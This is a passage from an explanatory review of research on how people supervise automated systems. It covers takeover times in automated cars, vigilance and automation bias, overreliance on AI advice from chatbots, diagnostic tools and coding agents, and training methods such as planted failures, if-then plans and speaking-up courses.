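| Her eyes were closed, compared with being alert and unoccupied | 1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
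| It is her first takeover in the experiment, not her second | 1.00 s | 6 or more |
| There is no request at all | 0.58 s | 6 or more |
| She cannot anticipate the request | 0.54 s | 4 or 5 |
| There is other traffic | 0.49 s | 4 or 5 |
| She is looking at a screen, with her hands free | 0.29 s | 6 or more |

Drivers take over more slowly when their hands are occupied than when only their eyes are. Watching a film on a mounted screen delays a driver by about a third of a second, while holding a tablet causes a delay of more than a second, partly because the driver has to put it somewhere. Zhang and colleagues recommend against letting drivers hold devices when they might have to take over urgently.

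The delays also combine. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all 520 averages, each condition multiplies the takeover time by a factor. A driver who is looking at a screen, with her hands free and no traffic around her, takes an average of 2.15 seconds to take over after an urgent request with a sound. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, traffic by 1.20, and having no sound by 1.24. With all three, the average is about 4.0 seconds, and the car in the example above would stop 5 metres before the hazard. A large share of drivers are slower than average, and most of those would hit it. The model assumes that the three conditions don't make each other's effects worse, which nobody has established.

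These are differences between averages. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a higher average nearly always had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably also widens the gap between typical and slowest drivers. They decline to say how much warning would be safe, because crashes may come from people who respond far more slowly than anyone recorded in an experiment of this size, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The published averages may also be too low, because any participant who never responded had no takeover time and was left out.

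### From the first touch to steady control

A takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers, but the driver may not yet be in proper control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers aged 28 to 67, who had all used the same motion-based simulator and its automation in earlier studies. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

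The drivers hardly corrected the steering for about the first ten seconds. Then they corrected it a great deal, and the car wandered within its lane. They took 35 to 40 seconds to settle down. The simulated car was travelling at 70 mph, which would take it about 310 metres in ten seconds and about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

Drivers steered better and kept their eyes on the road more steadily when the automation switched off on a schedule than when it switched off at moments when they were looking away. On the second drive, their gaze was erratic for up to 40 seconds, which is to be expected since they had been looking elsewhere. Over the whole manual stretch, the car's lane position varied by an average of 0.27 metres on the scheduled drive and 0.51 metres on the other, but the difference was not reliable because results varied so much between drivers on the second drive.

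Eriksson notes in his thesis that the automation in this experiment switched off without the takeover request used in other studies, which may explain some of the unsteadiness. The 40 seconds can't be assumed to hold in other conditions. The ten seconds of near-inactivity is even less likely to, since drivers in the study by Gold and colleagues braked or steered within four seconds when a tone sounded and a wreck appeared. The experiment does show that a driver can be back at the controls well before she is controlling the car steadily. Her first action may be enough if the hazard needs only a hard stop, but not if she has to steer through roadworks at 70 mph.

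### Drivers who saw the obstacle and did nothing

Switching off the automation when drivers looked away had one useful effect in Merat and colleagues' experiment. By the third time it happened, about half of them had learned to keep their eyes on the road so that it would stay on. A carmaker might hope that this solves the problem, because a driver who is already watching the road doesn't have to put anything down or look up before responding.

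In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo used real cars on a test track to study how to keep drivers engaged with automation that is highly reliable but not perfect. Participants supervised a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some participants were told explicitly what the system could not do. After half an hour without trouble, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, to which the automation did not respond.

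*How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a set of slides by Ljung Aust (2020), one of the researchers, reports that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The drivers who crashed were looking at the object when the car hit it. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%, and even 19% is far too high for a car that depends on its driver as the last safeguard.

A driver who is already looking at an obstacle, with her hands on the wheel, has completed most of what takes time in the other experiments, so slow reactions do not explain this well. Victor and colleagues conclude that she did not understand that she needed to act. In terms of the five steps of an intervention, she noticed the object but interpreted the scene wrongly. The car had dealt with everything on the road for half an hour, so she expected it to deal with this too, and she could not tell from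 the driver's seat that it was not going to brake until it was too late.

More warning time would help a driver who reacts slowly, but it would not help one who expects the car to stop, unless something in those seconds changed her mind. She can watch an obstacle approach for ten seconds as calmly as for three. Any system that checks on people by watching where they look has the same weakness, because a driver can look at the obstacle and still expect the car to stop. The driver-availability checks in Regulation 157 establish that somebody is awake in the seat, but they show little about what that person thinks the car will do.

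Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that it only assists and that the driver has to lead. The second option is hard to achieve, since some drivers in their experiment crashed even though they had been told about the automation's limits. In a follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses an eye-tracker to identify drivers who are not engaged enough. The car could then reduce its assistance or switch it off to get them to re-engage. The idea is promising, but a carmaker would have to find out how often the system withdraws help from attentive drivers, who are likely to resent frequent false alarms.

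### Startle and surprise

Pilots face the reverse of the Volvo drivers' problem when an automatic system disengages abruptly and loudly. Aviation psychologists distinguish two reactions to this. Startle is a bodily reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or an alarm. The muscles tense, the eyes blink and attention jumps to the source, and most of this passes within seconds. Surprise occurs when events contradict what a person expected. It can happen without a noise, and it lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits.

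If a faulty sensor makes the autopilot disconnect during a quiet night flight, the alarm may make the pilot jerk the controls before she has thought about anything. Measured by that first action, her response time would be excellent, even though the action was useless or worse. A moment later she is calm enough to fly, but her instruments show conflicting readings, and she might need a minute to work out what has failed. Startle disrupts how she acts and surprise disrupts how she interprets the situation, so a designer has to deal with them separately. A softer alarm reduces startle but doesn't show her which instrument is wrong.

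The risk of startling drivers limits how far car designers should go in making takeover requests harder to miss. Sound and vibration save more than a second over a purely visual request. But Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, who studied drivers on real roads in *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, advise designers to choose signals that avoid startling people and show clearly what the driver has to do. When there is time, a signal that begins gently and grows more insistent would be hard to miss without startling the driver. Five seconds is too short for that, and the signal may have to startle the driver somewhat to be noticed.

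### Remote operators and software agents

All the drivers in these experiments were sitting in the car. They had felt it accelerate and turn, and most had some idea of the traffic from the last time they looked up. A remote operator who takes a call from an automated taxi starts without this information. She has to open the video feed, find out where the vehicle is and what it was trying to do, and judge distances on a flat image. She can't feel the car braking, and she can hear a horn behind it only if the car has a microphone. Her commands then travel back over a network, which adds more delay. Bainbridge's plant operators also needed to learn the state of the system before taking over, and they did this by coming in before their shift.

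In an invented example, a remote operator takes 5 seconds to open a taxi's feed and 20 to understand it, and the network adds 1 second. At 30 m/s, the taxi would travel 780 metres in that time. No plausible improvement would make her fast enough to prevent a collision with something 200 metres ahead. The taxi has to brake by itself, and she can help once it has reached a safe state. Her response time should still be short because it then determines how long the taxi blocks a lane. A delivery robot moving at walking pace would travel about 39 metres in the same 26 seconds, so it should also stop before it calls her.

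The delay also grows if an operator looks after many vehicles. Calls are likely to come in bunches, because a flooded street or broken traffic lights will stop several taxis at once. The last taxi in the queue has to wait for all the others, and an average response time measured on an ordinary afternoon will not reflect that wait.

People who supervise software agents are often further away still. We can adapt the driver's calculation by counting actions instead of metres. Suppose an agent takes two actions a second and something goes wrong just after its user has left for a meeting. By the time she sees the alert ten minutes later, the agent has completed 2 × 600 = 1,200 more actions. If she checks each one for 5 seconds, she needs 100 minutes to find out what it did.

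How fast a person responds matters less than whether the agent keeps acting while it waits. With a human in the loop, the agent stops at the request and completes no further actions that depend on the answer, whether the person takes ten seconds or ten minutes. With a human on the loop, the agent keeps acting, so a user who gets back to her desk in one minute, which is quick for someone with other work, still finds 120 actions to check. A company can reduce that number by slowing the agent down while an alert is open. At one action a minute, a ten-minute absence leaves ten to check.

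### What a short experiment cannot reproduce

Drivers respond somewhat more slowly in simulators than on real roads. For a thesis, Eriksson repeated the unhurried takeovers in Tesla cars on public roads, where drivers took 3.08 seconds on average and the slowest took up to 15. A different group of drivers had taken about 1.4 seconds longer in the simulator. Some of the difference may come from equipment and experience, since the Tesla drivers knew the system and used a stalk beside the wheel, whereas the simulator had a touchscreen. But people may also be less worried about a crash that can't hurt them. The times had a similar spread in both groups, and Eriksson concludes that simulators are good for comparing conditions but less good for predicting exact times.

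Other features of these experiments make people look faster than they would be in ordinary use. Participants know that they are in a study and that something will probably happen. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people went through several conditions, and a second takeover was about a second faster than a first. Zhang and colleagues note that Green's 2000 review of braking experiments had already warned that repeated trials shorten response times. Rydström and colleagues found that drivers need repeated takeovers before they can resume control easily, and a driver whose first takeover request comes after eight months has not had that practice.

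Half an hour on a track also can't show how eight uneventful months would change a driver's expectations. After only thirty minutes, more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers trusted the car until it collided. Longer use might strengthen that trust, or people might learn where the system is weak if it makes small mistakes often enough for them to notice. The experiments can't show which is more likely, and the answer may differ between a system that errs weekly and one that errs once in several years.

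The experiments also have too few participants to detect rare failures. Suppose one driver in a thousand doesn't respond to an urgent request. An experiment with 28 participants, like Gold and colleagues', has a 97% chance of including no such driver. If a carmaker's fleet issues a million urgent requests a year, about a thousand of them would get no response at the same rate.

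## Experiments on overreliance

In most takeover experiments, a tone or a wreck in the road alerts the driver to the problem. An operator watching for rare faults often gets no such signal and has to notice the fault while everything else looks normal.

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three, so most of the decline in detection, known as the vigilance decrement, had set in within an hour.

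The volunteers' attention may have drifted, and they may also have become more reluctant to press the key when in doubt because real jumps were so rare. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the decline, since the same people had seen most of the jumps at the start. When Mackworth told volunteers whether they had caught each jump, the decline largely disappeared. The operator of a machine that seldom fails gets almost no such feedback.

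### Watching a machine while doing other work

Mackworth's volunteers had only the clock to watch, but many operators have other work. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen, as in a simplified cockpit. The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks. A program handled the third task, which was to monitor four gauges and correct any that went out of range. It missed some faults, and the participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. They knew the program was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

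For half the participants, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels. The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, the variable-reliability group caught more of the faults the program missed, and their detection rate passed 80% after 40 minutes. The constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

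Surprisingly, whether the unchanging program caught 14 faults or 9 made no clear difference, although with six people in each subgroup the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a first impression of a device and stop revising it. An operator whose program misses seven faults in ten minutes has plenty of reason to revise her impression, but only if she notices the misses.

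In a 1993 paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the same pattern after about 20 minutes of automation. They also found that people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. This is consistent with Mackworth's result, since his volunteers had to watch for much longer. The finding suggests that competing work causes much of the complacency.

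Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains complacency as a shift of attention. An operator who checks a gauge fifty times and finds nothing wrong gains more by looking elsewhere, and each uneventful check is another reason to look less often. Missing a failure doesn't correct this habit unless she later learns of it. The shift also has a benefit. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people kept the target centred more accurately when a program took over one of their other tasks. But they noticed only a quarter to a half of the small irregularities the researchers had built into the automated tasks.

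### Following advice that the instruments contradict

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) measured errors of omission and commission in 80 students who flew a simple simulator. Some of the students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and they knew it could be wrong. All the students' instruments were always correct.

The computer did not report six events that needed a response. Students who had the computer missed about 41% of these events, while students without it missed about 3%. People with an aid can therefore be much worse at catching the events it doesn't report than people without one. On six other occasions, the computer recommended an action that contradicted the instrument readings, and the students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. These figures cover only the moments when the computer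 failed, so they don't measure how much it helped at other times.

Parasuraman and Manzey also attribute automation bias partly to attention. Some people never look at the instrument that would prove the advice wrong, while others look at it and still follow the advice, apparently without taking in what they see.

This helps explain why experts are affected too. Expertise helps a person use the information she attends to, but an experienced pilot has as much competing work as a novice and has seen the automation succeed more often. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent these errors.

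*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and assigned them to standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
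|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with them. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to apparent AI advice rather than how a real product affects them. Experts may be more prone to overreliance just outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer using an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

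### When most warnings are false

*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, attributes much of the disuse caused by false alarms to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. Most of the others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

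Matching the response rate to the percentage of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, though it feels reasonable. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true one is as bad as answering a false one. An operator who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If ignoring a true alarm is much worse than answering a false one, the operator should answer all of them even when most are false.

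In the earlier example of a company whose detector flags 44 actions an hour, about one flag in ten marks a harmful action. If the reviewer answered one flag in ten at random, she would miss about 90% of the harmful actions the detector had found. She could do much better if she could tell at a glance which flags deserved attention.

False warnings also slow the responses people do make. *System operator response to warnings of danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people busy with another task responded more slowly when a smaller share of the warnings was true. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) found that false alarms damaged trust in both the alarm and its silence, even though an oversensitive alarm rarely misses anything. Missed events mainly damaged trust in the silence.

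### A robot that had already gone wrong

People may keep following a machine after they have seen it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. With half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot pointed to an exit that the participants had not used before, and all 26 followed its direction, although they could have left by the door they came in through.

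In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

The Straits Times lists the experiment among cases of automation bias, but people may also have followed the robot because they trusted the researchers. A participant who finds an emergency robot in a university building can reasonably assume somebody tested it. Workers may make the same assumption about a machine their employer has installed, so the result could still be relevant outside the laboratory even if this explanation is right.

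### Physicians and a failing AI

Unlike the robot's obvious mistake, a decline in a diagnostic AI's performance can happen without any visible sign. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a decline. In this randomised study, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

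Its recommendations were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image of a different recording as a further sign that something was broken.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with it whenever they were wrong, which was 42% of the time. Some of that agreement was probably their own error, since physicians also misjudge heart sounds without help.

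When the researchers asked the 48 physicians afterwards about the experiment in general, 6 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked specifically about changes in the system, 18 said so. Their average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own answers fell by about as much and began falling sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

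Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Earlier experiments had found that judging first reduces overreliance, so the researchers expected this group to do better. In the last block, it scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but judging first brought no overall benefit.

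The accuracy of the judge-first group's initial answers did not decline significantly across the four blocks, even when the images didn't match the sounds. These physicians could still do the task, but they lost accuracy by changing correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

The study covers a single task, and participants had no patient to examine or records to consult. Eighteen of them were final-year medical students, although experience did not appear to affect the results. The AI collapsed within 40 cases, always in the same order, whereas a real malfunction might be subtle or intermittent. A slow decline could be even harder to notice, but the experiment did not test this. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor such systems, because they can compare results across many patients.

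### Cognitive surrender

A diagnostic AI gives a short answer, while a chatbot can also defend a wrong answer with a fluent explanation. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people use such answers in puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

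In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven puzzles. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, the researchers secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

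Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer unaided. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference when participants left it closed, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points when they opened it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

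Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as her own judgement. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one part of the work but keeps reasoning. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether. The experiments recorded answers rather than thoughts, so they are stronger evidence that people followed the chatbot than that people stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible, and most of their participants had no way of knowing that this one was wrong half the time.

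In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people distinguished good advice from bad. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without money or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

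Even these participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% without one. The experiment combined money and feedback, so it can't show which helped. In ordinary use, people seldom learn within seconds whether the advice they followed was right.

### Checking a coding agent's work

The person supervising an AI agent may have to judge finished work that she didn't follow. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

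Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. According to the record of their actions, few had accepted the code without looking at it.

| What the participant did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
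| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in a different way. The largest drop is between the first and second rows, where people reran the example they had been given or told the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

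Most of these people failed at the noticing step of an intervention, even though they were looking for a defect, and a few saw the evidence but misinterpreted it. A company that counts how often its staff run tests would rate these participants as diligent. The participants who fixed a silent defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, and more of that time without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking.

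Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that people learn through programming to find errors, and that frequent use of agents does not teach people to oversee them.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

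Halfway through, the participants saw the results of their first three tasks, and their success rate with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that the experiment contained planted errors, which a programmer at work would have no particular reason to suspect.

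### Ignoring good advice and catching bad advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI designed to detect severe narrowing of a heart valve in ultrasound scans. The AI flagged every severe case among 200 patients, half of whom had the condition. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. They became faster and more consistent, but their overall ability to distinguish severe cases from others did not improve significantly. Most of their errors involved a less typical form of the disease, and the cardiologists kept making these errors when the AI indicated the right diagnosis.

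The physicians listening to heart sounds also did worse than their AI while it was working well. If they had accepted all its recommendations in the first block, they would have scored 90% instead of 81%.

Unlike the participants who followed the robot, some people become less willing to use a machine after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The difference may arise because a forecaster can easily fall back on her own opinion, whereas someone in a smoke-filled corridor wants to be told where to go. No experiment described here compares the two situations directly.

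People correct machines fairly well under some conditions. They caught the gauge program's failures when they had nothing else to do, and many caught them while busy if the program's reliability kept changing. In the last three heart-sound blocks, the physicians were more accurate than the AI, so they were rejecting at least some of its errors. They would have been more accurate without it, though.

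Overreliance also depends on how easily a person can check the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can increase overreliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If a coding agent explained its billing code in three fluent paragraphs, a reviewer would have little to check. If it showed her a $50 charge, a $50 refund and a balance of $50, she could see the mistake without reading any code.

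## Experiments on training people to intervene

Telling people that an automated system can fail does little to make them check it. Some of the Volvo drivers who crashed had heard about their car's limits, and the students who followed their simulator's wrong advice knew the computer could be wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for training that also changes what people do.

### Meeting failures in training

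In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing a failure works better than a warning. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels and gas flows, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds, and they also had two other tasks.

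All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter told those students how well they had detected the faults. The aid worked perfectly for the others.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The students trained with misses had also checked more readings while nothing seemed wrong, about 19 a minute against 14. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. The first group had apparently learned from a single miss in the test what the second had learned in training. The training is still worthwhile,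 because people then experience their first miss where it does no harm.

It did not make the students doubt the aid's diagnoses. For the last fault, the aid named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment from the same Berlin laboratory had instead shown students false diagnoses in training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at more readings during quiet periods. People seem to learn which function fails, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function. Of the five steps, a missed alarm trains noticing and a false diagnosis trains interpretation.

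Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined how long the effect of one failure lasts. They gave 88 students a similar simulation, in which the aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start. The aid then made either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it was wrong again. Two of the 44 students with an early failure followed the wrong advice at the end (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). The students' trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept being right, but they did not check its diagnoses less.

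The longest sessions lasted about two hours, but an operator needs the habit to last for months. Researchers in another experiment tested 45 people a week after training them on a simulated plant. The kind of training had affected how much people trusted the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test. Those who had trained with automation that missed faults were very likely to accept a false diagnosis, so even after a week their training had not carried over to a different kind of error.

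Checking more readings also does not help people who fail to take in what they see. Of the 11 students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment who followed the wrong advice, five had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. When the researchers then stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five could not report it correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. In a preceding experiment, students who caught a false diagnosis spent far longer than usual on the readings that did not fit, while most of those who missed it kept to their usual pace. A trainer could ask people to state what they expect a reading to be before they look at it, which might make a mismatch easier to notice, but Manzey and colleagues did not test this.

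*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That fits these experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", since exposure to failures made the errors rarer. The students who had experienced misses also looked at about a third more readings, and an operator with other work would have to find time for this extra checking.

### Planted test cases

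An employer can plant failures in ordinary work so that people keep encountering them. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. If the screener reports the threat, a message identifies it as a test. If she lets the bag through, she learns that she missed a planted threat.

Threats are planted because people overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report a target afterwards, when targets were rare and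 feedback had stopped. Those experiments measured detection in the laboratory, so they support planted tests as training for the noticing step but don't show whether the tests help with the later steps.

Tests can weaken the later steps. Suppose one bag in 100 contains a planted threat and one in ten million a real bomb. A screener would meet 100,000 planted threats for every real bomb, and each planted one would vanish when she pressed a button. When a threat doesn't vanish, she has to stop the belt, keep people away and call for help, but the tests haven't made her practise any of this. She may also hesitate because she mistakes a real bomb for another test. If the software reuses its pictures, she can learn those pictures rather than what bombs look like.

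Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. The employer would record whether the reviewer catches them, and a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer's attention has slipped. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors and gets four a week will miss at least one in 59% of weeks (1 − 0.8⁴), even if her attention never changes. An employer would need about 30 planted errors, or nearly two months at that rate, to distinguish her reliably from a reviewer who catches only 60%. The employer must also ensure that a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer approves it.

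### If-then plans

An operator who has noticed a fault can still lose time deciding what to do. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, settles that in advance. Unlike a goal such as "I want to be careful with payments", the plan names a cue and a response: "If a payment goes to an account that isn't in the supplier's record, I pause the agent." Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that such a plan creates a strong link between the two, so that the cue triggers the action. The person also has the cue in mind and can spot it more easily.

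Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests of these plans, with more than 8,000 participants. On average, people who made a plan did better than people who didn't by 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. The 0.65 is not a success rate of 65% (The Behavioral Scientist, *implementation intentions*).

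A later meta-analysis of 642 tests found that planning had average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. At the lower end, the average person with a plan does better than only about 61% of people without one. The effects were larger when the plan had an if-then form, when people were highly motivated and when they had rehearsed the plan. An employer can have staff use the if-then form and rehearse their plans.

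Both averages cover many kinds of goals, so neither shows how much faster a plan would make someone stop a machine. Applying them to operators is an inference, and it depends on finding a good cue. The plan "If the car isn't going to brake, I brake" would not have helped the Volvo drivers, because they could not tell what the car was going to do. "If something is in my lane and the car hasn't slowed by the point where I would brake, I brake" uses only cues a driver can see and feel. But it would also make the driver brake unnecessarily whenever the car brakes later than she would, which is harmless on a test track but could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway.

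### Challenging a superior

Some people know what they should do but hold back because somebody senior disagrees. Airlines have taught junior pilots to challenge captains since around 1980, as part of a teamwork course called crew resource management. One common rule is to state the concern, repeat it if the captain doesn't respond, and then act. This trains people to decide that they may intervene, and then to intervene.

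*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of team training courses for flight crews. Crews generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as intended, but the review could not establish whether flying had become safer. The courses also teach much besides speaking up, so their results can't be attributed to that part alone.

Experiments in simulated operating theatres have studied speaking up on its own, with conflicting results. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put 40 trainee anaesthetists through a scenario in which superiors made questionable decisions. The researchers then taught the trainees how to object and gave them another scenario. The trainees challenged their superiors more effectively the second time. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may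 have come from having seen a similar scenario before.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a randomised experiment with 71 practising anaesthetists. Some took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and then took part in a simulated operation, while the others did the operation first. The two groups behaved much the same during the operation. This result deserves more weight than those of non-randomised studies, although it concerns experienced doctors, whose habits may be harder to change than trainees'.

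An operator who wants to halt an automated system may face the same obstacle if a manager wants to keep it running. It is less clear whether practice at challenging a surgeon would make her more willing to contradict a computer. She doesn't risk offending a computer, but she may doubt her own judgement when its recommendations have usually been right.

### Moral exercises for people who oversee AI

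Speaking-up courses assume that the junior person has already recognised that something is wrong. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried to develop the ability to recognise problems through structured group reflection, adapted from how early monastic communities made decisions. Like Gorichanaz, they draw on Vallor's account of how practice forms character.

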